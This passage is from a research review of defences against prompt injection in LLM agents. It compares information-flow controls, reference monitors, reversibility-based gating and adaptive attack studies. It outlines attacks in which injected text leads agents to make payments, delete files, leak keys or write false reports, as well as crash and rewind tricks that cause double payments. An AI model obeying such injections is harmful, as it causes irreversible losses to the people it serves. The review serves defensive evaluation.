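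Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, after correcting for misjudged cases, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off, because the model could open the variables, and none succeeded with the checks on. That last result depends on correct labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would arrive. An operator would have to work that out without a list of the attacks.

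### What enforcement costs

The checks also stop legitimate work. The table shows the share of user tasks each agent completed in Costa and colleagues' tests when it was not under attack.

| Setting | No checks | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack workspace | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

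Hiding data recovers much of the loss in three of the four settings, but in banking the agent still completes only about half its tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design because the file could contain anything. Some other failures occurred because the model confused variable names or opened data unnecessarily. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

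CaMeL's reported drop in task completion is smaller. It solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. A firm shouldn't use these figures to choose between CaMeL and FIDES, because they depend so much on the choice of model and policy.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons make enforcement look worse than it is. Many real agents ask the user before every consequential call, because nobody trusts them to act alone. An undefended agent that completes 84% of its tasks in a benchmark would need someone to approve its calls in practice. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many tasks an agent finishes without asking for approval. They write this as TCR@0, and more generally define

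`TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)`

The paper compares four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. The last agent in the table, Prudentia, is the paper's own extension of FIDES. The model in Prudentia is told the policies in advance, so it can plan around them.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
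| Asks only when a call fails a label check | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, enforcement lets an agent do more by itself. Prudentia also needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, and no attack succeeded. Without protection, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks had succeeded, depending on the model and the website. But the users in WASP ask only for a comment or an upvote, and the agent can do both without reading untrusted text. The result is therefore weak evidence about jobs like the accounts assistant's.

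Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by asking the user to vouch for a document instead of each tool call. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once and the agent will carry out all ten items. But if the email also contains an eleventh item that the user overlooked, the agent will treat that as trusted too. For irreversible actions, a firm may prefer to have the user approve each item separately.

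Kolluri and colleagues also warn that label checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because they don't catch the model's own mistakes. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious without reading the description, and changed the password. Every check passed because the agent had looked only at trusted data.

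Newer systems are designed to track untrusted data more precisely so they can block less. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two such systems from 2026. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted data through both the language model and the ordinary software around it. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a call.

### Testing monitors with real models

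Much of the evidence so far concerns whole systems, but Aljumaily and colleagues tested the reference monitor itself by putting four monitors of increasing strength behind the same agent. They wrote 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. Five of the tools only read from sources such as email or a database. The other seven can send email, post data to a web server, write or delete files, change a configuration, run system commands, or alter a setpoint on industrial equipment.

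The monitors form a ladder:

- **P1** checks only whether the tool is on an approved list.
- **P2n** also checks the arguments, but naively.
- **P2h** hardens those checks against disguised arguments, such as a file path that leads out of the permitted folder.
- **P3** allows only the specific actions that the user's task needs, and restricts where confidential data may go.

A separate program decided whether each executed call was one that the user's request had authorised. It never consulted the monitors.

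The agents were two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each faced 156 attack runs per defence. In each run, a tool returned realistic text containing an injected instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which the model proposed the attacker's call and the share in which the attacker's goal was carried out.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: carried out | 7B: proposed | 7B: carried out |
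|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| P1 | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| P2n | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| P2h | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| P3 | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| P3, spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With P3 in place, the attacker still persuaded the models in 64% and 84% of runs, but few of the attacks succeeded. All 14 successful attacks, two on the smaller model and 12 on the larger, came from a single task. The user had asked for a report on the pressure in some equipment, and the injection made the agent write a false one. P3 allowed the call because the task was to write a report. With the larger model, the attack seems to have succeeded in every run of that task, so a monitor's average success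 rate can hide a task on which it offers no protection. Someone can correct a false report, but an engineer may already have acted on it.

The larger model did even better with spotlighting and a detector, which stopped every attack, including the one on the report, so these results don't show that monitors always beat defences inside the model. But the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had rewritten to get past the detector. The same kind of detector let 10% of attacks through with the smaller model, whereas P3 limited both models to the same single failure. P3 and the detector together stopped every attack on both models.

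With P3, the larger model completed 99% of tasks when there was no attack, the same as with no defence. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%, apparently because P3 blocked the model's own mistakes. Without a defence, it made an unauthorised call in 40% of these runs, and P3 blocked all such calls. The same rules therefore protect an owner against both accidental and malicious deletions.

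The most important limitation of these results is that P3's list of permitted actions is identical to the one the scoring program used to decide what was authorised. P3's low failure rate is thus partly built into the test, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. A firm would have no such list to copy and would have to write its own. The researchers also wrote all 13 tasks, and neither model is close to the frontier. About 13% of the smaller model's attack runs ended in empty or unreadable output, which may hide some successful attacks.

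### What the simulations add

The naive and hardened monitors did equally well with the real models, because the models copied the attacker's arguments without disguising them. To test disguises, Aljumaily and colleagues fed the monitors 33 variants of harmful calls with no model involved. P1 would have allowed 27 of them, P2n 18, P2h 6 and P3 only 1. Two monitors with the same written rules can therefore differ greatly against an attacker who probes the code.

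The rest of the study is simulation. The monitors are real programs, but a formula decides whether the imaginary model obeys an injection. The simulated attackers have five levels:

- **A0** uses a plain instruction.
- **A1** pretends to have authority.
- **A2** disguises the instruction or forges the markings around it.
- **A3** adapts over as many as 25 attempts, trying different arguments and remembering which ones the monitor blocked.
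- **A4** has full control of the model and tries every attack in the library in every variant.

Every defence inside the model failed completely against A3, but that result deserves little weight. The formula assumes that such defences wear down with repeated attempts, which doesn't fit the detector's perfect score with the larger real model. It also assumes that stronger attacks work more often. In tests of the smaller model, an instruction supposedly required by the document's owner succeeded 50% of the time, while an urgent system notice, which the researchers had ranked as stronger, succeeded only 4% of the time.

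The A4 results depend much less on the formula, because the model always obeys. They come closest to directly testing the compromised-model assumption.

| Monitor | Runs with any unauthorised action | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| P1 | 92% | 62% |
| P2n | 92% | 62% |
| P2h | 62% | 8% |
| P3 | 23% | 0% |

P3 stopped every severe action even when the attacker controlled the model completely, but it didn't stop every irreversible one. Aljumaily and colleagues scored each tool from 0 to 10 and counted scores of 8 or more as severe. Changing a configuration counted as severe, although the firm can restore it from its records. Deleting a file (7) and sending an email (5) did not, although an email can't be unsent. What got past P3 was mostly false content in permitted reports and emails, including a phishing link in an email that the user had asked the agent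 to send.

P3 also needs complete rules to achieve this. In another simulation, each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, as if the operator had forgotten it. The average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on the same ten-point scale. With a 40% chance, it reached 3.21. Adding a simulated human reviewer reduced the harm but couldn't make up for the missing rules.

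## Third view: restrict actions by whether they can be undone

An operator who forgets a rule leaves a gap that a compromised model can use, and even a well-trained model sometimes obeys an injection. Supporters of the third view expect both kinds of failure, so they would check only the tool calls that nobody can undo and let the agent make the rest freely.

The earlier formula for expected loss shows why this might work. If the firm usually notices a problem in time and can then recover everything, it can tolerate a fairly high chance that a harmful call executes.

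The UT Austin lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* apply this idea to coding agents. An agent may read and edit project files without asking, because the programmer can see and reverse each edit. It must ask before it publishes code or installs a package, and a sandbox blocks uploads to unapproved sites. According to the slides, people click through routine requests, so they should decide beforehand which actions must never become routine.

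This approach also relies on software outside the model, but the check is easier. Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor needed a list of authorised actions for each task. A rule based on reversibility depends on what a tool does and whether the firm can reverse it, which an operator can largely work out once per tool.

### Making actions reversible

The simplest method is to save a copy first. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that copies a file's contents and metadata before the agent overwrites or deletes it. The agent can't alter the copies, and the user can restore one with a command. The email about deleting past invoices would then cause the accounts firm some inconvenience but no lasting loss, provided someone noticed in time. By default, Parallax keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so if an attacker got the agent to make enough further changes, the system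 might discard its copies of the invoices. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, also leaves a gap because it doesn't copy files larger than 10 MB, according to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Restoring a snapshot does not reverse a payment. Fokou claims that no action within the system's own control is truly irreversible, but he excludes sent emails and calls to outside services, and recommends human approval for those. In his tests, Parallax's validator blocked 98.9% of 280 harmful calls before they ran. He reports no test of how well snapshots repair the damage from calls that get through.

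Where a copy can't help, a further action may repair some of the damage. The Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987, pairs each step `Tᵢ` with a compensating step `Cᵢ`. If step `Tⱼ` fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

`T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Tⱼ fails → Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁`

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. It stores the booking references and cancellation terms outside the model, since the model may no longer have them by then. The traveller still pays any cancellation fees.

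For the accounts assistant, the compensating step for `send_payment` would be a request to cancel the transfer or return the money, which works if the bank is still holding the payment or the recipient is honest. For `delete_file`, it would be restoring the file, which requires a copy. A saga also starts compensating when a step fails, so it wouldn't start in a successful attack, where every step succeeds and the bank confirms the £9,000 payment as normal. Chang and Geng add separate agents that check for broken constraints, but they tested the system on planning problems, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner around a delayed flight, and not against attackers.

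A firm can also postpone the irreversible step. In staged execution, the agent's call only prepares an action, and other software carries it out later. `send_payment` would add the payment to a queue that goes to the bank the next day, and `delete_file` would move the file to a folder that the firm empties once a month. Both actions can be undone until then, which gives someone time to notice an attack. In the earlier example, a one-day hold with a morning review cut the average loss to £450.

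The agent must have no way to shorten the delay, because a compromised agent would use it to release payments early. The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the queue. Under a simple delay, the payment goes out. Parallax instead treats an approval request as refused if nobody answers within 300 seconds. Refusing by default is safer for an irreversible call, but a supplier may be paid late because a manager was briefly unavailable.

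### POLAR: looking for a way back before the call

Before an agent makes a call, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the call can be undone. A person first writes a description of each tool that changes something, including what would reverse its effects. When the agent proposes a call, the software searches these descriptions and the current records for a sequence of calls that would undo it. It then gives each step `u` in that sequence a score, `φ(u)`, from 0 to 1. In the table, `w` is the confidence that the description's writer assigned to it.

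| What the description states | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | `w` |
| An inverse exists under a certain condition | `w` if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates, with some loss | `w × (1 − loss)` |
| The call uses something up permanently or has effects outside the system | 0 |

The whole sequence `π` gets the score of its weakest step:

`φ(π) = min φ(u)`

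In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the software refuses the call if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose `w` is 0.95 for the accounts assistant's tools. Deleting a file with a current backup scores 0.95 and goes ahead, but the score drops to 0 if the backup is out of date. A payment that the bank will cancel for a fee, with the loss set at 0.1, scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and also goes ahead. An immediate payment scores 0. POLAR would therefore refuse both the attacker's £9,000 payment and the clerk's genuine £2,400 payment, because the score measures only whether the firm can recover the money. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user instead of refusing, but withheld its comparative results because their records conflicted.

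POLAR was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns, many of which customers may have wanted.

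The airline gains may not come from POLAR's search for ways to undo actions. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version refused almost every change. It still gained 0.087 points over an unprotected agent, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model may do better because POLAR stops it from making changes, many of which would have been wrong. The study involved no attackers, so it doesn't show whether POLAR prevents harm from injections.

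### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five classes that an operator can assign to tools in advance. The last column of the table applies them to the accounts assistant.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Reading an email |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the saved earlier state unaided, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Deleting a file after saving a copy |
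| R2, compensable | A known action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | A payment the bank will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Deleting a file that only the IT department can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorisation | An immediate payment |

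A program assigns each call's class from a tool registry and the call's arguments, without consulting a language model. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and an unknown tool counts as R4 unless a trusted source has described its effects. An operator can lower a file deletion to R1 by declaring what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. Unless the program receives confirmation of the copy before the call runs, the original class applies. Saving a file can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

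Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. An agent could use the 364 tools in R0 and R1 without asking, but the R0 tools change nothing. Letting agents do recoverable work freely would therefore cover only 31 of the 203 tools that change something, and more than half of the 203 make changes that can't be undone. These counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

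The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. He rated 148 of them, and his rating matched the registry for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. He agreed with the registry on 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but he moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to stricter classes. R1 tools can make changes without asking, so a wrong R1 label could let a harmful call through. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Sufi's review isn't independent, because he co-wrote the paper.

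### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kang and colleagues used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the agent in all of them. Of these runs, 949 contained an injection and 1,209 did not. For each policy, the researchers counted the calls at which the agent would have had to stop and ask for approval.

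Their main policy, the session guard, uses the five classes but also depends on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared the guard with a simple read/write rule that requires the agent to ask before every change.

The attacker's goal came about in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of them.

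| Policy | Attack calls stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with copies of files | 29 | 1,903 |
| Session guard, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

All 11 of the guard's extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure, since the address can carry private data. This precaution is sensible for an agent with access to such data, but the extra catches provide no new evidence about payments. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the guard and the read/write rule stopped the same six attack calls and made the same eight requests in benign runs.

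The guard also failed to provide the main benefit that supporters of this view hope for, which is fewer approval requests. It made about 1.6 requests per benign run, as did the read/write rule. Saving copies of files removed only one request. Asking only before high-severity calls cut requests by 43%, but missed 20 of the 29 attack calls.

These benchmarks may be a poor test of the idea because they contain few actions that a saved copy could make reversible. Only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files qualified, and 14 of those were in runs with an injection. The guard might do better with a coding agent that spends most of its time editing files. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 attack calls.

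### When the information about a tool is wrong

An operator who doesn't want to classify hundreds of tools might rely on the suppliers' descriptions. MCP, for example, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but under the standard, operators should not trust these hints unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare the hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. If an operator had relied on the hints, 14 tools that Waghmare and Sufi had labelled irreversible would have run without asking for approval. Their labels may be wrong in some of these cases, but an attacker who can add tools to an agent, as in Zhang and colleagues' threat model, can also write false hints.

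Even an accurate description of a tool can omit a condition. Waghmare and Sufi labelled the tool that commits changes in Git as restorable. The documented way to undo a commit worked in their ordinary tests, but when a merge was in progress, it lost Git's record of the merge.

### When restoring a file destroys later work

People may keep working between an attack and its discovery. Waghmare and Sufi tested a file that an agent had edited and a colleague had then edited. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A method that compares versions of the file removed only the agent's edit when the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs. When they had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

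In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check for the original state would have passed. The accounts firm could lose work in the same way if a clerk corrected an invoice after the attack and someone then restored the whole folder from a snapshot.

### When restoring the agent repeats its actions

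Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. A checkpoint restores the agent's own state `s`, but not the state `W` of the outside world:

`(s₀, W₀) → pay → (s₁, W₁) → restore → (s₀, W₁)`

After the restore, the agent's records show no payment, although the bank has already made one. The agent may then pay again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could make an agent pay twice by crashing it after the first payment. A user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent creates a random reference number, makes the payment and requests confirmation from a service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the payment, and it pays again with a new reference number, so the bank doesn't recognise the duplicate. In tests with a simulated bank,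 all 10 restores led to a second payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

Bob's response doesn't have to contain an instruction, so training a model to ignore injected instructions wouldn't prevent this attack. The accounts firm might prevent it by having ordinary software derive the reference number from the invoice, so that a repeated payment would have the same number.

Restoring an agent can also let it reuse an approval. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment of approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

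Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, their system would return the recorded result for a repeated call and block a different one until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't evaluated the system, which would rely on a language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) builds on their work with tests of five frameworks and a fix for the software that saves checkpoints.

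Wu and colleagues demonstrated a similar double payment in LangGraph, a widely used framework. They also caused Cline, a coding agent, to leak emails. The agent set up email forwarding on a test mailbox, then switched to a real one for a read-only check. A malicious service caused an error, and the user restored the agent's task history to a point before it set up the forwarding. The agent set up forwarding again, but the mail service was still connected to the real mailbox. The user's attempt to recover from the error therefore caused real emails to be forwarded, which could not be undone.

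### When reversible steps lead to an irreversible loss

A reversible call can still make a later loss possible. Suppose the firm keeps a register of suppliers' account numbers and lets the assistant update it without asking, because the firm saves every earlier version. An injected email gets the assistant to replace one supplier's number with the attacker's. The next day, a clerk orders a genuine payment to that supplier. Whoever approves the payment sees a real invoice, the correct amount and the account number on file, but the money goes to the attacker.

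To prevent this, the firm would have to treat the edit as seriously as the payments that depend on it. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard covers chains where an agent reads data and then sends it out, but it would miss this chain if it classified the edit as a restorable change. Parallax has a related weakness, which Fokou acknowledges. It checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so an agent could write a harmful script in one call and run it in the next.

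### Why disclosure needs a different defence

None of these methods can make leaked information secret again. In an example from the UT Austin slides, an agent reviews code from an unknown contributor, and a comment in the code tells it to upload the programmer's private key to an outside site. Saved checkpoints don't help once the key has been uploaded. A sandbox can prevent the theft by stopping the agent from reading files outside the project or from connecting to unapproved sites.

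Classifying disclosure as irreversible therefore identifies the danger, but preventing disclosure requires limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data, as the second view recommends. The classification can also miss some disclosures. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, sending content to outsiders is always R4, but a change that notifies someone as a side effect takes the class of the change itself. If an agent edits a shared document and the software emails the new text to everyone on the project, the edit may count as restorable even though people outside the firm have read it.

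## How persistent an attacker must be assumed

Sorting actions by reversibility identifies the calls that a defence must never let through, but an operator also has to decide how many attempts to expect from an attacker. People who see the same test results disagree about this. A success rate of one injection in 500 attempts is reassuring if the attacker gets only a few tries and the firm can recover what it loses, but much less so if the attacker can easily make many attempts and a single success can't be undone. The Decoder took the reassuring view of Anthropic's figures when it reported that injections fail against Opus 5 "in almost every case".

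### What a low rate adds up to

An attacker whose independent attempts each have a 0.2% chance of success has a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, 18% in 100 and 86% in 1,000, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Anthropic published Gray Swan benchmark results for both one attempt and 15, which can be used to check how well the formula fits.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
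|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances against all three models. Rounding accounts for some of the gap. A reported 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, a true rate of 0.45% would give 6.5%. But rounding makes almost no difference for Sol, where the prediction is nearly double the measured rate.

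Most of the remaining gap probably comes from correlation between attempts. Similar texts tend to fail together, and some tasks are easier to hijack than others. Suppose attacks work 5% of the time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others. The average is still 0.2% per attempt, but the average chance of success within 15 attempts is only 2.1%, close to the figure for Opus 5. Attackers would never succeed in more than that one scenario, however many attempts they made.

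Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on graphical interfaces, where the agent reads the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, show this kind of clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% succeeded. All the successes came in one scenario, where about 1 attempt in 13 worked. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. When successes cluster like this, most deployments are safer than the average suggests but a few are far more exposed, and a firm can't easily tell which kind it has.

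### One text, many readers

An attacker can get many tries from a single text. As Anthropic points out, one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. If 10,000 agent runs read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of hijacks is:

`10,000 × 0.002 = 20`

The expected number is 20 whether or not the runs are independent, but correlation affects how the hijacks are distributed. If 0.2% is an average over many different texts, most texts might hijack no agents while a few hijack hundreds.

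The harm depends on what the hijacked agents do. If each deletes a file that its owner can restore, the 20 owners lose a little time, but if each makes an immediate payment of £9,000, they lose £180,000 in total. An owner who notices a first loss can switch their agent off, but this doesn't help the other 19 unless someone warns them in time.

A real page could hijack agents more or less often than this, because a benchmark average may not carry over. There are several reasons to expect fewer hijacks. Gray Swan's testers selected attacks that worked well across several models, and Anthropic ran Opus 5 without additional safeguards. An attack on a public page also has to work whatever its readers' agents are doing, and many will have no payment tool.

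On the other hand, some readers will use weaker models, and an attacker can practise in private and publish only the text that works best. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their public competition on the models those attacks had beaten. At least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. The reruns used the same scenarios, so the attacks might do worse in other scenarios, but they show how much more often a tested text can succeed than the average attempt.

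### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many of the low rates that developers report come from attacks that someone wrote before the defence existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that testers should assume an attacker who knows the defence, revises the attack to beat it and has plenty of computing power. In October 2025 they reported breaking 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. They had four methods available and chose whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence:

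- **Gradients:** a program uses the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes attacks and learns from how well each one does.
- **Search:** a program keeps the most promising texts and has a language model vary them, over many generations.
- **People:** more than 500 participants in an online competition write attacks by hand.

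Two of the defences target jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues tested ten against injection, and the table shows the best reported results for seven of those.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
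| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The 95% success rate against MELON is for an attacker who knew the defence fully, but the search program reached 76% without knowing that the defence existed. The figures aren't suitable for ranking the defences because the tests differed. For instance, the attacker in the StruQ test only had to make a model print a set phrase.

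On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants between them succeeded in every one, the search program in 69%, and a fixed attack in none. Pooling the efforts of hundreds of participants favours them in this comparison, but a popular product may face that many attackers too.

Nasr and colleagues made assumptions that favoured the attacker. When they attacked the classifiers, their program received a confidence score after each try, though an operator could keep that score secret. They also ignored the cost of an attack because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the way a good cipher is, because breaking the cipher would take more computing power than anyone has. An attacker who has found a working text can also try it on other firms, which lowers the cost of each theft, so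 an attack that costs £20,000 may be worthwhile even if each firm has only £9,000 to steal.

The results apply most directly to defences meant to recognise or resist hostile text. None of the 12 defences is a reference monitor that blocks calls by fixed rules, so the study doesn't show how well such a monitor would work. The results are also weaker evidence about the latest training methods. Nasr and colleagues note that, for image classifiers, adversarial training has provided meaningful protection only when developers generate new attacks during training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were not trained this way, but OpenAI's work with GPT-Red comes closer.

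Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using agents built on two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their attacker had the weights of the agent and the defence, and added a string of characters to the planted instruction. A program adjusted the string to make the model more likely to begin the harmful tool call and, when the defence included a detector, to make the detector classify the text as harmless.

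Every attack adapted to a defence succeeded more than half the time. The original attacks hijacked the Llama agent in only 9% of cases even when it had no defence, so adapted attacks did better against a defended agent than fixed attacks did against an undefended one. A detector that flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks on the Vicuna agent caught only one of the adapted ones. However, an attacker can't directly calculate the strings these attacks use for a commercial model whose weights are secret, and neither the Llama nor the Vicuna model is close to the frontier.

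### Programs that learn to attack

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to write text that makes a planted instruction more effective. An attacker using this method must be able to run the agent and find out whether the planted action happened, but doesn't need the target's weights.

Learning from that result alone is difficult, because nearly all early attempts fail and a failure doesn't indicate which text came closest. AutoInject therefore asks another model to compare each new text with the best one so far and estimate which is more likely to work. Its reward is:

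`R = α × r_sec + β × r_util + γ × r_pref`

Here `r_sec` measures whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, `r_util` whether it also finished the user's task, and `r_pref` how the new text compares with the previous best. The weights `α`, `β` and `γ` set how much each part counts. The program can therefore improve even while every attack fails. It was also able to learn attacks that let the agent finish the user's task, and a user who gets the expected result has less reason to look for a problem.

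The table compares AutoInject with the best of six handwritten attacks on AgentDojo. AutoInject could make up to 260 attempts for each pair of user task and attacker goal.

| Agent's model | Best handwritten attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |

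Some of the improvement comes from having more tries. But AutoInject also outperformed other automated attackers with similar budgets, so it probably uses its tries better. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the results don't show how AutoInject would do against Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

An attacker can also adapt without any training. IterInject, by a different group of Chen and colleagues, classifies each attempt as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored, then gives a language model the full record to help it write a better attack. Against an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, InjecAgent's original attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time and IterInject's succeeded 64.5%. IterInject needed fewer than three rounds of revision per target on average, so limiting an attacker to ten tries would have given that agent little protection.

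In the same study, revising attacks with IterInject raised their success rate against an undefended DeepSeek agent on AgentDojo from 32.9% to 47.8%. With a filter that limits which tools the agent can use, both fixed and revised attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time. Rewording an instruction doesn't help if the agent has no access to the tool it names. The filter gives less protection against a data-flow attack.

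### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 gives the best evidence of what happens when many attackers keep trying. It ran for three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and covered tool-use, coding and computer-use scenarios.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not appear to be using up a limited supply of weaknesses. For several models, the rise sped up between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing effective strategies they had found. The most widely applicable template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes to the wording.

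But the total includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so a steady rise doesn't mean that attackers eventually succeeded in every scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An operator who looked only at the 0.5% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 would miss that persistent attackers beat it in more than a third of the scenarios.

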